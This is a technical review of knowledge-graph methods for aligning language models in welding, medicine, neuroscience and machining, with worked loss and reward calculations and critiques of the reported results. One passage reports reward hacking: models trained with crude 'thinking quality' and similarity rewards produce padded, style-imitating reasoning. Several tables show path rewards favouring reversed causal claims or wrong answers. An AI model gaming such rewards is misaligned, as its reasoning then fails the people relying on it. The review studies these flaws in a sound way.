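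Kulkarni and colleagues describe the search as checking at each step that the relations are consistent, but their pseudocode tests only whether two entities are related, whatever the type of relation. The search could therefore follow an INCOMPATIBLE_WITH link from "thick sections" to "high travel speed", then a CAUSES link to "low heat input". Read as a chain of reasoning, this path suggests that thick sections lead to low heat input, even though the first link means that thick sections and high travel speed should not be combined. To avoid this error, the search has to take the type of each relation into account.

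### The penalty for the welding answer

The full objective mixes the DPO loss with a graph term:

L = α × L_DPO + (1 − α) × L_PKG

L_PKG = average of [λ₁V(y) + λ₂(1 − C(y)) + λ₃(1 − R(y))]

A larger α gives the experts' preferences more influence and the graph less, while the three λs set the balance within the graph term. V is the violation penalty, calculated by multiplying a weight by a severity score for each rule the answer breaks and adding up the results. C is entity coverage, the share of entities in the answer that are also in the graph. R is the average confidence of the answer's reasoning paths.

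Kulkarni and colleagues give no values for the weights, severities or path confidences, so this example uses invented ones. Every rule has a weight of 1, and every λ equals 1. The severities are 1.0 for exceeding the current limit, 0.6 for lacking alternating current, 0.6 for the forbidden pairing of direct current with argon, and 0.4 for the wrong heat input. The welding answer breaks all four rules, so V = 2.6.

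The answer contains eleven entities: aluminium, GTAW, direct current, welding current, voltage, travel speed, efficiency, heat input, penetration, argon and gas flow. If the graph has all but gas flow, C is 10/11, or 0.91. The link from high current to penetration supplies one path, and with a confidence of 0.9 for that path, R = 0.9. The penalty is 2.6 + 0.09 + 0.1 = 2.79.

A corrected answer uses alternating current at 375 A and is otherwise unchanged. This correction also makes the stated heat input of 0.9 kJ/mm right. V drops to 0 and the penalty to 0.19.

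| Answer | V | C | R | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: direct current, 600 A | 2.6 | 0.91 | 0.9 | 2.79 |
| Corrected: alternating current, 375 A | 0 | 0.91 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| Corrected, plus three true statements about things outside the graph | 0 | 0.71 | 0.9 | 0.39 |
| "Aluminium welding requires alternating current" and nothing else | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

V clearly separates the bad answer from the good one, but it penalises the use of direct current twice. With these severities, that one mistake adds 1.2 to V, more than the 1.0 added by a current 100 A over the limit.

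The last two rows show a problem with C. Suppose the corrected answer also tells the welder to wipe the plate with acetone, brush it with stainless steel and use 4043 filler, a common aluminium alloy. This is ordinary good advice, but if the graph has no entry for the three items, C falls to 10/14 and the penalty doubles. In effect, C applies a closed-world reading to a small reference graph, treating anything missing from it as wrong. The best-scoring answer in the table is a single sentence that gives the welder no settings. It cannot exceed the current limit because it doesn't mention a current, and it names so few entities that they can easily all be in the graph.

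C also doesn't measure whether a statement is true. "Argon prevents aluminium" would get the maximum coverage score because both entities are in the graph. When the λs are equal, the difference between naming only known entities and naming none counts as much as one violation of severity 1. Anyone using the method would therefore need to choose the weights carefully, but without the missing values, it is impossible to tell how Kulkarni and colleagues balanced them.

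### Why the printed formula gives no training signal

Training uses the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, to adjust a model's parameters so that the loss falls. In the printed formula, L_PKG is a penalty averaged over answers in the dataset. Those answers stay the same throughout training, as do their violations, entities and paths, so changing the model's parameters doesn't change L_PKG and its gradient is zero.

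The remaining gradient is α times that of ordinary DPO, so PKG-DPO, taken literally, is plain DPO with smaller steps. The invented welding answer would add the same 2.79 × (1 − α) to the loss at every training step, and this penalty would not make the model less likely to write it.

Plain DPO and PKG-DPO nevertheless produced very different results in the experiment, so the company's software presumably did something that isn't in the formula. There are several ways to make the idea work.

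One option is to compute the penalty on new answers that the model writes during training, since these do depend on its parameters. But a model writes in discrete words, and as Rafailov and colleagues explain, developers cannot simply differentiate a reward on such text, so they typically use reinforcement learning. That would work, but it would lose the simplicity that makes DPO attractive.

Another approach is to use the rules to choose the training pairs. *Spatial-Agent* (2026), a system for geographical questions, does this with plans laid out as graphs. The preferred plan satisfies five constraints, such as containing no loops and having compatible data types, and the rejected plan breaks at least one. In the welding case, the corrected answer would be preferred and the original rejected. Ordinary DPO could then train on the pair, though it would treat minor and dangerous errors alike.

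A score can also enter the loss itself. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract an offset Δ that grows with the difference in quality between the two answers:

L = −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l) − Δ)

The two welding answers differ by 2.6 in graph penalty. With Δ = 2.6, the pair has a weight of 0.93 at the start of training, compared with 0.5 under plain DPO. When the gap between the implicit rewards reaches 2.6, the weight has fallen to 0.5 with the offset and to 0.07 under plain DPO. This reading fits PKG-DPO's enriched training data, which include graph scores for both the chosen and the rejected answer. None of the printed loss terms uses those scores.

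An offset does not help when the experts preferred the wrong answer. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) presents F-DPO, a method that handles this case. Each answer has a label, factual or hallucinated. If the chosen answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. It then requires a larger margin for every pair in which exactly one answer is factual, and applies plain DPO to the other pairs. A welding version could replace the labels with the results of checking answers against the knowledge graph.

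DPO also has difficulty when two answers differ in only a few words, for example when one gives 375 A and the other 600 A. Choi, Jeong and Park (2026) point out in *KARMA* that DPO spreads its training signal over the whole text, most of which the two answers share. They generate contrasting answers from paths in a knowledge graph and direct the signal to the slots where the entities differ.

These versions would train different models from the same data. Without knowing which one Milwaukee Tool ran, another laboratory could not repeat the experiment.

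### The results

Kulkarni and colleagues compared PKG-DPO with four other methods, all applied to Phi-3-mini. "DPO + rules" filters the answers of a model already trained with DPO. PC-DPO checks feasibility during training. KG-DPO uses features from a knowledge graph but no physics-specific constraints.

| Method | Answers with a violation | Answers with a critical violation | Physics score | Use of graph knowledge | Parameter accuracy | Qualitative alignment |
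|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 23.4% | 8.7% | 0.64 | 42.1% | 35.8% | 58.3% |
| DPO + rules | 18.2% | 6.3% | 0.71 | 48.7% | 41.2% | 64.1% |
| PC-DPO | 19.8% | 7.1% | 0.68 | 45.3% | 38.9% | 61.7% |
| KG-DPO | 7.6% | 1.2% | 0.80 | 83.8% | 65.4% | 79.2% |
| PKG-DPO | 6.3% | 1.4% | 0.89 | 78.9% | 73.1% | 84.6% |

Critical violations are those that could make a recommendation dangerous or nonsensical. The physics score combines adherence to physical principles and quality of reasoning. The last three columns rate how fully an answer draws on the graph, how precise its values and equations are, and how well its reasoning fits accepted physics.

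The headline figure of 17% is the relative drop from KG-DPO's 7.6% to PKG-DPO's 6.3%, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. PKG-DPO is 17.1 points lower than plain DPO, but KG-DPO is already 15.8 points lower. If the table is right, nearly all of the improvement over plain DPO came from whatever KG-DPO does, and very little from the physics constraints that PKG-DPO adds.

PKG-DPO does worse than KG-DPO on critical violations, however, with a rate of 1.4% against 1.2%, which is 17% higher. Kulkarni and colleagues call this difference marginal and within acceptable variance, which is reasonable, but their abstract reports a difference of the same relative size that favours their method. They also describe the improvements over plain DPO as 45% in use of graph knowledge and 40% in parameter accuracy. The table shows gains of 37 percentage points in each case, or relative gains of 87% and 104%.

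Whether 7.6% and 6.3% really differ depends on the number of test answers, which Kulkarni and colleagues do not state. The usual formula for the number needed from each model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two violation rates, and the constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. Distinguishing 7.6% from 6.3% requires about 6,000 answers per model, and distinguishing 1.4% from 1.2% requires about 50,000. About 80 would be enough to separate KG-DPO from plain DPO.

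The dataset has 10,250 entries, most of which presumably went into training. If 1,000 were left for testing, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 2.2 points, larger than the 1.3 points observed. A test of that size would detect a true difference of 1.3 points about one time in five. A paired analysis of the same questions might need fewer answers, but the tables contain only overall percentages. They also don't show how much retraining each model from a different random start would change the results.

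The larger gap, between plain DPO and the two graph methods, is far too big to be sampling noise for any sensible test size. It is still hard to interpret because the table has no row for Phi-3-mini before training, and plain DPO can make a model less accurate, as Chaduvula and colleagues found with seven open-weight models. They measured hallucination as the share of answers that scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

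| Model | Before training | Plain DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Plain DPO raised the rate in five of the seven models. Chaduvula and colleagues attribute this to preference data that reward fluent and confident answers whether or not they are correct. If plain DPO had the same effect on Phi-3-mini, part of PKG-DPO's advantage over plain DPO comes from avoiding the damage that plain DPO caused.

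F-DPO beat plain DPO on every model, which is good evidence that a factuality signal inside the loss can work. For Qwen2.5-14B, swapping the mislabelled pairs reduced plain DPO's 8.0% to 3.6%, the larger margin alone reduced it to 3.2%, and the two together reduced it to 0.8%. GPT-4o-mini produced both the training labels and the test scores, so some of the gain may reflect its biases. A separate test on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, is more reassuring. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on questions with a single correct option rose from 50.0% to 58.5% with F-DPO and fell to 47.2% with plain DPO. PKG-DPO has no comparable test on an outside benchmark.

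### Training and testing with the same graph

Kulkarni and colleagues say their evaluation combined expert assessment, automated checks against the knowledge graph and error analysis, but they do not report the experts' judgements separately. To the extent that the violation rates come from the graph, they measure how well a model agrees with the same graph it was trained to agree with.

Such a test would not reveal wrong or missing rules. Under the overly broad rules discussed earlier, a model could recommend 450 A for thin aluminium sheet without committing a violation, yet lose points for correctly describing direct-current welding under helium. A fairer test would check the model's answers against a welding handbook that was not used to build the graph or, better still, against actual welds.

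The figure for "DPO + rules" is also hard to explain, because 18.2% of the answers still contain violations after filtering. A filter that applied the same rules as the scorer would leave none, though some questions would go unanswered. The filter must have used different rules or let some flagged answers through. A simple alternative would be to reject any answer that fails and ask again. If plain DPO breaks a rule 23.4% of the time and the attempts are independent, three attempts would all fail only 1.3% of the time. The true figure would be higher, because real attempts at a hard question tend to fail together. Comparing this method with training on the graph would still show whether the training is worth the extra work.

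Two of the baselines are also hard to identify. For PC-DPO, the paper cites *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which is about bias in language models that grade answers. For KG-DPO, the closest competitor, it cites work on predicting missing links in knowledge graphs. Neither reference describes the baseline, so the only description of each is one line in the paper.

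The appendix to PKG-DPO contains a prompt for a language model that grades two answers to a welding question. The chosen answer always comes first, which could bias the grades because language-model judges can favour an answer for its position. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers from ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, an open model, on 80 questions. Vicuna won 51.3% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second. ChatGPT, when used as the judge, leaned towards the second answer, and Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second. Later models also show position bias. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17. Wang and colleagues recommend grading each pair in both orders and averaging the scores.

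Changing the order would not be enough, because the prompt also gives the judge the chosen answer's score, the difference between the scores and the reason for the experts' preference. The judge can therefore agree with the experts without assessing the physics. Kulkarni and colleagues do not say which of their six measures, if any, depend on this judge.

The three sample pairs in the appendix suggest that the model learned to sound quantitative. In the pair about how shielding gas affects the arc, the rejected answer states that argon gives a stable arc because it is easier to ionise and that helium makes the arc hotter. Both statements are true, but the answer received 11 points out of 20, while one with ionisation energies and thermal conductivities received 18. The other two rejected answers are also more vague than false. Since neither answer in pairs like these breaks a rule, they do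 little to teach a model that 600 A is too much.

Even the sample answer with a perfect 20 contains mistakes. It concerns laser welding, where an intense beam vaporises a narrow cavity, or keyhole, in the metal. According to the answer, radiation pressure of 0.1 to 1 MPa holds the keyhole open at power densities of around 10⁷ W/cm². In fact, the vapour leaving the surface pushes the metal back. The pressure of absorbed light is its intensity divided by the speed of light, or about 300 pascals here, which is at least 300 times less than the answer's figure.

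The same answer is also internally inconsistent. In its formula, weld depth grows with the square root of power density, so a fourfold increase in power density, from 5 × 10⁶ to 2 × 10⁷ W/cm², should double the depth from 2 mm to 4 mm. The answer gives 8 mm. The graph's heat-input check recomputes a number from a stated equation in this way, but no such check seems to have been applied to the training data, and DPO then raised the probability of this text.

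### Limits the engineers acknowledge

Kulkarni and colleagues list four limitations. Each new field needs its own graph, experts have to identify the constraints, the graph cannot cover every subtlety and edge case, and graph-based reasoning adds about 15% to the time a model takes to answer.

The 15% delay is surprising for a training method. DPO changes the values of a model's parameters but not their number, so the trained model should run as fast as before. The delay implies that the system also consults the graph while answering. If it did so during the tests, some of the improvement may have come from those checks rather than from training, and the tables don't show how much.

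The PKG-DPO paper suggests future work on building graphs automatically, covering several branches of physics at once, representing uncertainty in the constraints and letting experts refine the rules interactively. Automatic construction would save a lot of labour but remove some of the human review that justifies trusting the graph to guide training.

### Related tests on other models

PKG-DPO appears to have no published replication, either on Phi-3-mini or on a newer model. Two studies of alloys have tested the broader idea of deriving preferences from technical rules or calculations.

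*Preference Learning from Physics-Based Feedback* used DPO to tune LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and OLMo-2 to design a class of superalloys. The preferences came from thermodynamic calculations of which phases an alloy would form. The software scores proposed alloys before the model is trained on them, so the physics does affect training by determining which alloy in each pair is preferred. A calculation can also evaluate a composition missing from a knowledge graph, though its results are only as good as the thermodynamic model behind it.

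Yu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Blind Guess to Informed Judgment*, trained small Qwen3 and Hunyuan models to assess high-entropy alloys, which mix several metals in substantial proportions. For each alloy, they paired an assessment written with expert rules with one written without them, and used DPO to train the models to prefer the first. The trained models need no rules or retrieval when they answer. Yu and colleagues report large gains in accuracy, but the reference scores are averages of assessments by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which they also describe as teacher models. The accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with the teachers, and an error that both teachers share would count as correct.

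A welding study with measured data gives a better idea of how far current models are from reliable settings. In *Closed-loop weld lobe development in resistance spot welding using large language models*, Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used eleven "weld lobes" from published experiments. A weld lobe is the region of current and welding time that produces acceptable spot welds for particular materials and equipment. They asked each model for settings three times per lobe. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 each gave settings inside the lobe 27.3% of the time, and the small open model Gemma never did. When the researchers added passages from welding papers to the prompt, GPT-5.6's rate rose to 33.3% and Claude's fell to 24.2%.

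Many of the failures would satisfy every universal limit in the PKG-DPO graph. For one aluminium–steel joint, GPT-5.6 proposed 16 kA for 900 milliseconds, although the experiments had covered only 300 to 500 milliseconds. That setting violates no law of thermodynamics, so ruling it out requires a numeric bound for that joint and electrode force, which someone has to find by making test welds.

The models did much better once they could learn from trials. Yang and colleagues built a simulated laboratory from the published measurements, let each model choose 30 trial welds, and reported the outcome after each one. They scored each predicted lobe by its overlap with the measured one, where 1 is a perfect match. Claude rose from 0.13 to 0.90, GPT-5.6 from 0.18 to 0.82 and Gemma from 0.19 to 0.70, with no additional training. The simulation left out electrode wear and the variation among real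 welds, so a workshop would probably need more trials. A lobe mapped this way could supply the conditional bounds that a graph of general welding knowledge lacks.

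## Rewarding reasoning that follows graph paths: a medical model

The PKG-DPO penalty, as printed, scored stored answers, so it gave no training signal. A graph can instead score new answers that a model writes during training. Kansal and Jha, two engineers at Princeton University, tried this for medicine in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (January 2026). They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions, rewarding right answers and reasoning that names the entities on a path through a medical graph. Accuracy on their test rose from 76.0% to 83.6%. Their experiments on a smaller model suggest that most of this kind of gain comes from rewarding right answers, and that rewarding the graph path adds little.

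### Questions made from paths

The graph comes from the Unified Medical Language System, a large collection of medical vocabularies. Software picks a path of connected triples, and a language model turns it into a question that describes a patient and offers four possible answers. Each question comes with its path and a sample of good reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The 24,660 training questions use paths of one to three links. The test, ICD-Bench, has 3,675 questions on paths of two to five links, so some are longer than any in training. Kansal and Jha first fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, to reproduce the sample reasoning and answers for 19,660 questions, then used the other 5,000 for reinforcement learning. Both stages seem necessary. An 8-billion-parameter version reached 70.2% at best with reinforcement learning alone and 70.9% with fine-tuning alone.

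### How GRPO turns a score into training

For the second stage they used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes several answers to the same question, and software gives each finished answer a reward R. It then calculates each answer's advantage A, which compares its reward with the others in the group:

A = (R − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

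*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with five answers to a maths problem, three right (reward 1) and two wrong (reward 0). The mean is 0.6, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.82 and each wrong one −1.22. Training then moves the model's parameters in this direction, averaged over the group:

A × gradient of log π(y given x)

Here π(y given x) is the probability that the model writes answer y to question x. Training raises this probability when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative.

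The reward can be any number that software can compute from the text, even a word count. It needs no gradient because it enters the update only as a fixed weight. The gradient comes from the probability of the text, which changes smoothly with the parameters. The usual version of GRPO also limits how far one update can move the probabilities and penalises the model for drifting too far from a frozen copy.

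The method is coarse because, as *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) explains, every token in an answer shares the same advantage. A false sentence in a well-rewarded answer therefore becomes more likely along with the rest. If all the answers in a group have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

### The reward, worked through

Kansal and Jha add a reward for the answer to a reward for the path:

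R = R_answer + R_path

R_answer = +0.1 if the answer is right, −1 if it is wrong

R_path = 1.2 × coverage + 0.3 if at least two path words appear, up to a maximum of 1.5

Coverage is the share of words in the path's entity names that appear in the model's reasoning. Another factor reduces the path reward if the text repeats itself. The cap of 1.5 has no effect, since full coverage plus the bonus gives exactly 1.5.

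The following example uses two facts from *Repair Before Reinforce* (Fonseka and Jha, 2026), a later paper from the same laboratory. Diabetes mellitus is a cause of gastroparesis, a condition in which the stomach empties too slowly, and the drug metoclopramide treats it. Suppose a question describes a diabetic patient with gastroparesis and asks which drug to give. The path words are "diabetes", "mellitus", "gastroparesis" and "metoclopramide".

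| Invented reasoning | Chosen option | Path words | R_path | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes mellitus causes gastroparesis, and metoclopramide treats it | Right | 4 of 4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Gastroparesis causes diabetes mellitus, and metoclopramide treats it | Right | 4 of 4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Metoclopramide speeds up a slow stomach | Right | 1 of 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Diabetes mellitus causes gastroparesis, but metoclopramide makes it worse | Wrong | 4 of 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
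| Gastroparesis calls for some other drug | Wrong | 1 of 4 | 0.3 | −0.7 |

The first two rows have the same reward even though the second reverses cause and effect. The formula counts only the words for entities, so "A causes B", "B causes A" and "A has nothing to do with B" all get the same score. The graph stores typed relations, which would allow a much stricter test, but the reward doesn't use them. Kansal and Jha describe the reward as covering the path's triples, and their pseudocode mentions verifying triples, but the formula does neither.

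*Explore-on-Graph* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule for a similar purpose. A triple counts only if its subject, relation and object all appear in the reasoning. This checks the relation but still not its direction, so "gastroparesis causes diabetes mellitus" would match the triple stating that diabetes mellitus causes gastroparesis. The rule also looks for exact strings, so it would reject a correct paraphrase such as "leads to".

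The table also shows a wrong answer (0.5) scoring higher than a right one (0.4). This should be rare, because the wrong answer needs a path reward more than 1.1 higher, and most reasoning repeats some path words from the question. A more common problem arises when both answers are wrong. To save memory, Kansal and Jha sampled only two answers per question. Unless the two rewards are equal, the higher-scoring answer gets an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however small the difference. (Some software calculates the standard deviation differently, which gives ±0.71.) If both answers are wrong, training therefore raises the probability of the one that names more of the path.

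If both answers are right, path words again decide which one training favours. A model that is right 71% of the time will get both answers right or both wrong on at least 59% of questions. The path reward, though meant as a supplement, can therefore determine the direction of most updates.

### Results and ablations

After fine-tuning on all 24,660 questions, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 75.95%. It scored 83.62% when 5,000 of those questions were used for reinforcement learning instead. The gain was larger on longer paths, at 7.5% for four links and 11.1% for five. Shuffling the wrong options lowered both models' scores by only about one point, so neither seems to depend much on option order.

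Kansal and Jha also compared their model with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since superseded. Their model beat both on five-link questions, scoring 89.3%. QwQ-Med-3, a 32-billion-parameter medical model trained on similar data, was a closer match. With a majority vote over 16 answers, their smaller model scored 59.1% on the hardest questions, against 49.7% for QwQ-Med-3. QwQ-Med-3 led by 96.8% to 94.2% on the easiest questions, and the smaller model led by less than two points at the three levels between.

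To find out which reward was responsible, they trained the 8-billion-parameter version with different combinations.

| Reward after fine-tuning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 70.86% |
| Path only | 79.29% |
| Answer only (+1 right, 0 wrong) | 79.46% |
| Answer only (+0.1 right, −1 wrong) | 79.54% |
| Path and answer (+1, 0) | 68.03% |
| Path and answer (+0.1, −1) | 82.20% |
| All rewards | 55.21% |

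Rewarding right answers alone raised accuracy by 8.7 points, and adding the path reward raised it by another 2.7. On a test of this size, 2.7 points is more than sampling error in the questions would explain. The gain could still come from variation between training runs, because the table reports only one accuracy for each reward.

The two rows that combine path and answer are a reason to take that possibility seriously. Kansal and Jha attribute the jump from 68.03% to 82.20% to the heavier penalty for wrong answers, but GRPO's arithmetic makes this doubtful. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that when there are only two possible rewards, the size of the advantage depends only on how many answers in the group are right. Rewards of +0.1 and −1 should therefore train a model the same way as +1 and 0. Consistent with this, the two answer-only rows differ by less than 0.1 points.

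Adding the path reward changes this only slightly. The gap between a right and a wrong answer is 1.1 with one pair of constants and 1.0 with the other, so switching pairs would seldom change which of two answers ranks higher. Something else must account for most of the 14 points, perhaps an unstable run, another setting or a mistake in the table. The same 68.03% also appears in another table in the paper, for a run with a different reward. If accuracy can vary this much for unknown reasons, a gain of 2.7 points is weak evidence that the path reward helps. Without prior fine-tuning, adding the path reward to the answer reward lowered accuracy at all three training sizes, by 1.8 to 3.3 points.

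The "all rewards" run included two further scores. One measured how many words the model's reasoning shared with Gemini's. The other, for "thinking quality", gave half its marks for reasoning longer than 20 characters, 30% for words such as "first" and "therefore", and 20% for numbered lists. A model can satisfy these criteria without reasoning any better, a problem known as reward hacking. Kansal and Jha report that the thinking-quality reward often produced useless chains of reasoning, and that the similarity reward encouraged imitation of style. Combining all the rewards left the model almost 16 points worse than fine-tuning alone. The path reward's repetition factor and its bonus for naming two entities give some protection against reward hacking, but if the software splits names into words, "diabetes mellitus" alone earns the bonus.

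### Training and testing on one graph

Kansal and Jha used the same graph for the training questions, the rewards and the test questions to keep them consistent. They also checked for memorisation. Most test questions share at least one triple with the training set, but only 1.0% (about 37 questions) contain a chain of three triples that also appears there. Accuracy was 78.4% on those questions and 82.0% on questions with no shared triples. The first group is too small for the difference to mean much, but there is no sign that the high score comes from repeated paths.

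As with PKG-DPO, testing a model with the graph used to train it cannot reveal errors in that graph. It also puts general models at a disadvantage, because they were not trained on this style of question, and a correct answer from GPT-5.2 could be marked wrong if it contradicts an incorrect triple.

A long path also may not require long reasoning. The model did best on five-link questions, which should be the hardest if every link added a step that could go wrong. Kansal and Jha take this as a sign that it learned to combine facts, but one of their sample questions suggests that some long-path questions may need fewer steps. It concerns a 17-year-old with Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, whose doctor is considering drugs to rebuild her muscle mass. The correct answer is the risk of birth defects from anabolic steroids. The path in the graph passes through brain tumours and hydroxycarbamide,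 a cancer drug, before reaching pregnancy and the steroid oxandrolone. Brain tumours and hydroxycarbamide are irrelevant to the decision, and a doctor could answer the question using only one of the five links. The model chose correctly without mentioning either the tumours or hydroxycarbamide.

### Rewarding reasoning only when the answer is right

Two designs from May 2026 use an answer gate, which gives reasoning no reward if the final answer is wrong. *Knowledge-to-Verification* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in agriculture, law and medicine. Its software builds a graph from a collection of texts, selects three entities joined by two relations and hides one of them. A language model turns the rest into a fill-in-the-blank question, and a simple program can check the answer against the hidden name.

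To score the reasoning, a language model writes a checklist for each question, and a smaller model judges whether the reasoning meets each item. A correct answer earns 6 points plus the fraction of checklist items its reasoning meets. Wrong answers earn no points for correctness or reasoning, but any answer can earn up to 0.75 points for its format.

A checklist can test relations that word overlap misses. For instance, one item requires the reasoning to place the gene TRPV4 in a specific region of chromosome 12. But the question already states that location, so a model could satisfy the item by repeating the question.

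Yuan and colleagues also trained their 3-billion-parameter Qwen model without each part of the reward, and tested it on outside benchmarks.

| Reward | SeedBench (agriculture) | LawBench | MedQA (medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, with gated reasoning | 62.8% | 43.3% | 78.5% |
| Answer only | 61.6% | 38.0% | 75.9% |
| Answer, with ungated reasoning | 53.4% | 35.1% | 72.2% |
| Reasoning only | 43.5% | 36.9% | 66.9% |

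Rewarding the reasoning helped only when the gate was in place. Without it, the answers grew longer and scored well on the checklists but were wrong more often. With no answer reward, the answers became so long that the computers ran out of memory after about 500 steps.

The ungated result probably arises because the training method compares answers within each group. Yuan and colleagues sampled eight answers per question with a variant of GRPO. A wrong answer could earn at most 1 point for its reasoning, so it could never outscore a right one. But if all eight answers were wrong, the ungated reward still favoured the one whose reasoning looked best. Kansal and Jha's reward has the same weakness, and it can also score a wrong answer above a right one.

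These benchmarks did not come from the training graph, so they are better evidence of useful knowledge than ICD-Bench. The full method also beat the developers' own instruction-tuned version of the same Qwen model, which scored 73.0% on MedQA. Two doctoral students compared 200 entities and 200 relations from the graph with the source texts and found 97.0% of the entities and 95.5% of the relations faithful, though a faithful triple can still repeat an error in the text.

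The second design, from *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (Stephen and Jha, 2026), is closer to the medical model. Stephen and Jha extracted a graph of 19,755 triples from a neuroscience textbook, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on questions with one or two links, and used 5,000 two-link questions for reinforcement learning. A right answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, minus a penalty for excessive length. Only right answers earn a path reward, which is capped at 0.8, so a right answer with full path coverage earns 1.8 before any length penalty.

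On 3,000 questions with three to five links, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 87.3% with fine-tuning and to 89.5% with reinforcement learning. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.8% without training on the textbook. Reinforcement learning helped most on five-link questions, adding 3.2 points. Stephen and Jha credit the path reward but did not train a model without it or without the gate, so its share of the gain is unknown.

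Stephen and Jha's reward still counts words for entities and ignores relations. They report that the model repeatedly names the right entities but gives the wrong relation, for example by describing a modulating effect as an inhibiting one. The path reward cannot discourage this mistake if the model still chooses the right option. Their sample answer also shows how loosely reasoning can follow a path. They say it goes from local interneurons, which connect nearby nerve cells, to the cerebellum and then to voluntary movement, but the printed reasoning mentions neither interneurons nor the cerebellum.

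By September 2026 the Princeton laboratory had added the gate to its original medical reward. Fonseka and Jha trained models on graphs about diabetes and gastroparesis and found that reinforcement learning alone added 0.1 to 1.2 points on questions with three to five links. It added 1.3 to 3.3 points when they first retrained the models on single facts the models had got wrong. Rewarding a model for combining the facts along a path helps little if it doesn't know those facts. Fonseka and Jha did not test the reward without its gate, so Yuan and colleagues' experiment remains the best evidence that gating helps.

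None of the three projects, the original medical model and the two from May, measured hallucination directly. Like the KGR tests, they counted right answers but not false statements in the reasoning, and a gate doesn't remove those statements if the answer is right. In the Ewing's sarcoma example, Kansal and Jha's model picked the correct option after stating that a 17-year-old is "not yet of childbearing age". Their test counts that response as a success, and their reward would not have penalized the false statement.

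## Giving the model graph facts before it answers: machining and river engineering

Graph retrieval adds relevant triples to the prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, unlike the training methods in the last two sections. This suits factories and public authorities, since an engineer can correct a fact in the graph without retraining the model. Two studies, one on machining and one on Japanese river standards, tested models with and without facts from a graph. Scores were higher with the facts in both studies, but neither counted how often a model had the right fact in its prompt and still gave a wrong answer.

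### From the question to the prompt

Suppose a machinist asks what cutting speed to use for drilling aluminium. A typical system works through five steps:

1. It picks out "aluminium" and "drilling" and matches them to entities in the graph.
2. It collects the triples that contain those entities, and sometimes triples one or two links further away.
3. It scores the triples for relevance and keeps the best ones, because irrelevant facts take up room and can mislead the model.
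4. It writes a prompt containing an instruction, the selected triples and the question.
5. The model answers.

The last step is ordinary text generation. The model generates each word from its parameters and the prompt, which now includes the graph facts, so it can still write a different number from the one in the prompt. Only a check made after the answer, like those described earlier, could catch that error.

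### ARKNESS: a graph made from machining documents

Hoang, Gorsich and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models*, presented ARKNESS, a retrieval system for computer numerical control (CNC) machining, in which a program steers the cutting tool. They illustrate the need for it with a question about a ¼-20 tap. A tap cuts a screw thread inside a hole, and ¼-20 means a thread a quarter of an inch across with 20 turns per inch. A model without the graph recommended first drilling an 8 mm hole for a guaranteed perfect fit. A quarter of an inch is 6.35 mm, so the tap would drop through without cutting anything. Machinists usually size the hole by subtracting the distance between turns from the diameter, which gives 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20 inches, or about 5.1 mm.

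The small graph in the same illustration could not have supplied the answer either, because it links the tap drill to a clearance height but contains no drill sizes. Hoang and colleagues do not name the model that made the mistake or report ARKNESS's answer to this question.

GPT-4o built the full graph by reading nine documents paragraph by paragraph and writing out triples, each with the passage that supports it. The graph has 4,329 triples, including 1,902 from a single beginners' guide to CNC machining. It uses 1,251 different relation labels, or about one for every three or four triples. These labels are phrases taken from the text, such as "is used for" and "performs", so they don't allow the tests that typed relations do.

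The graph is also very fragmented. Connecting all 6,659 entities would take at least 6,658 triples. The graph has only 4,329, so it must contain at least 2,330 separate pieces, averaging fewer than three entities each. This can happen when the software stores a list as one entity. For example, the object of one extracted triple is "milling, drilling, cutting, and engraving", which has no link to "drilling". Extraction errors and omissions fragment the graph further.

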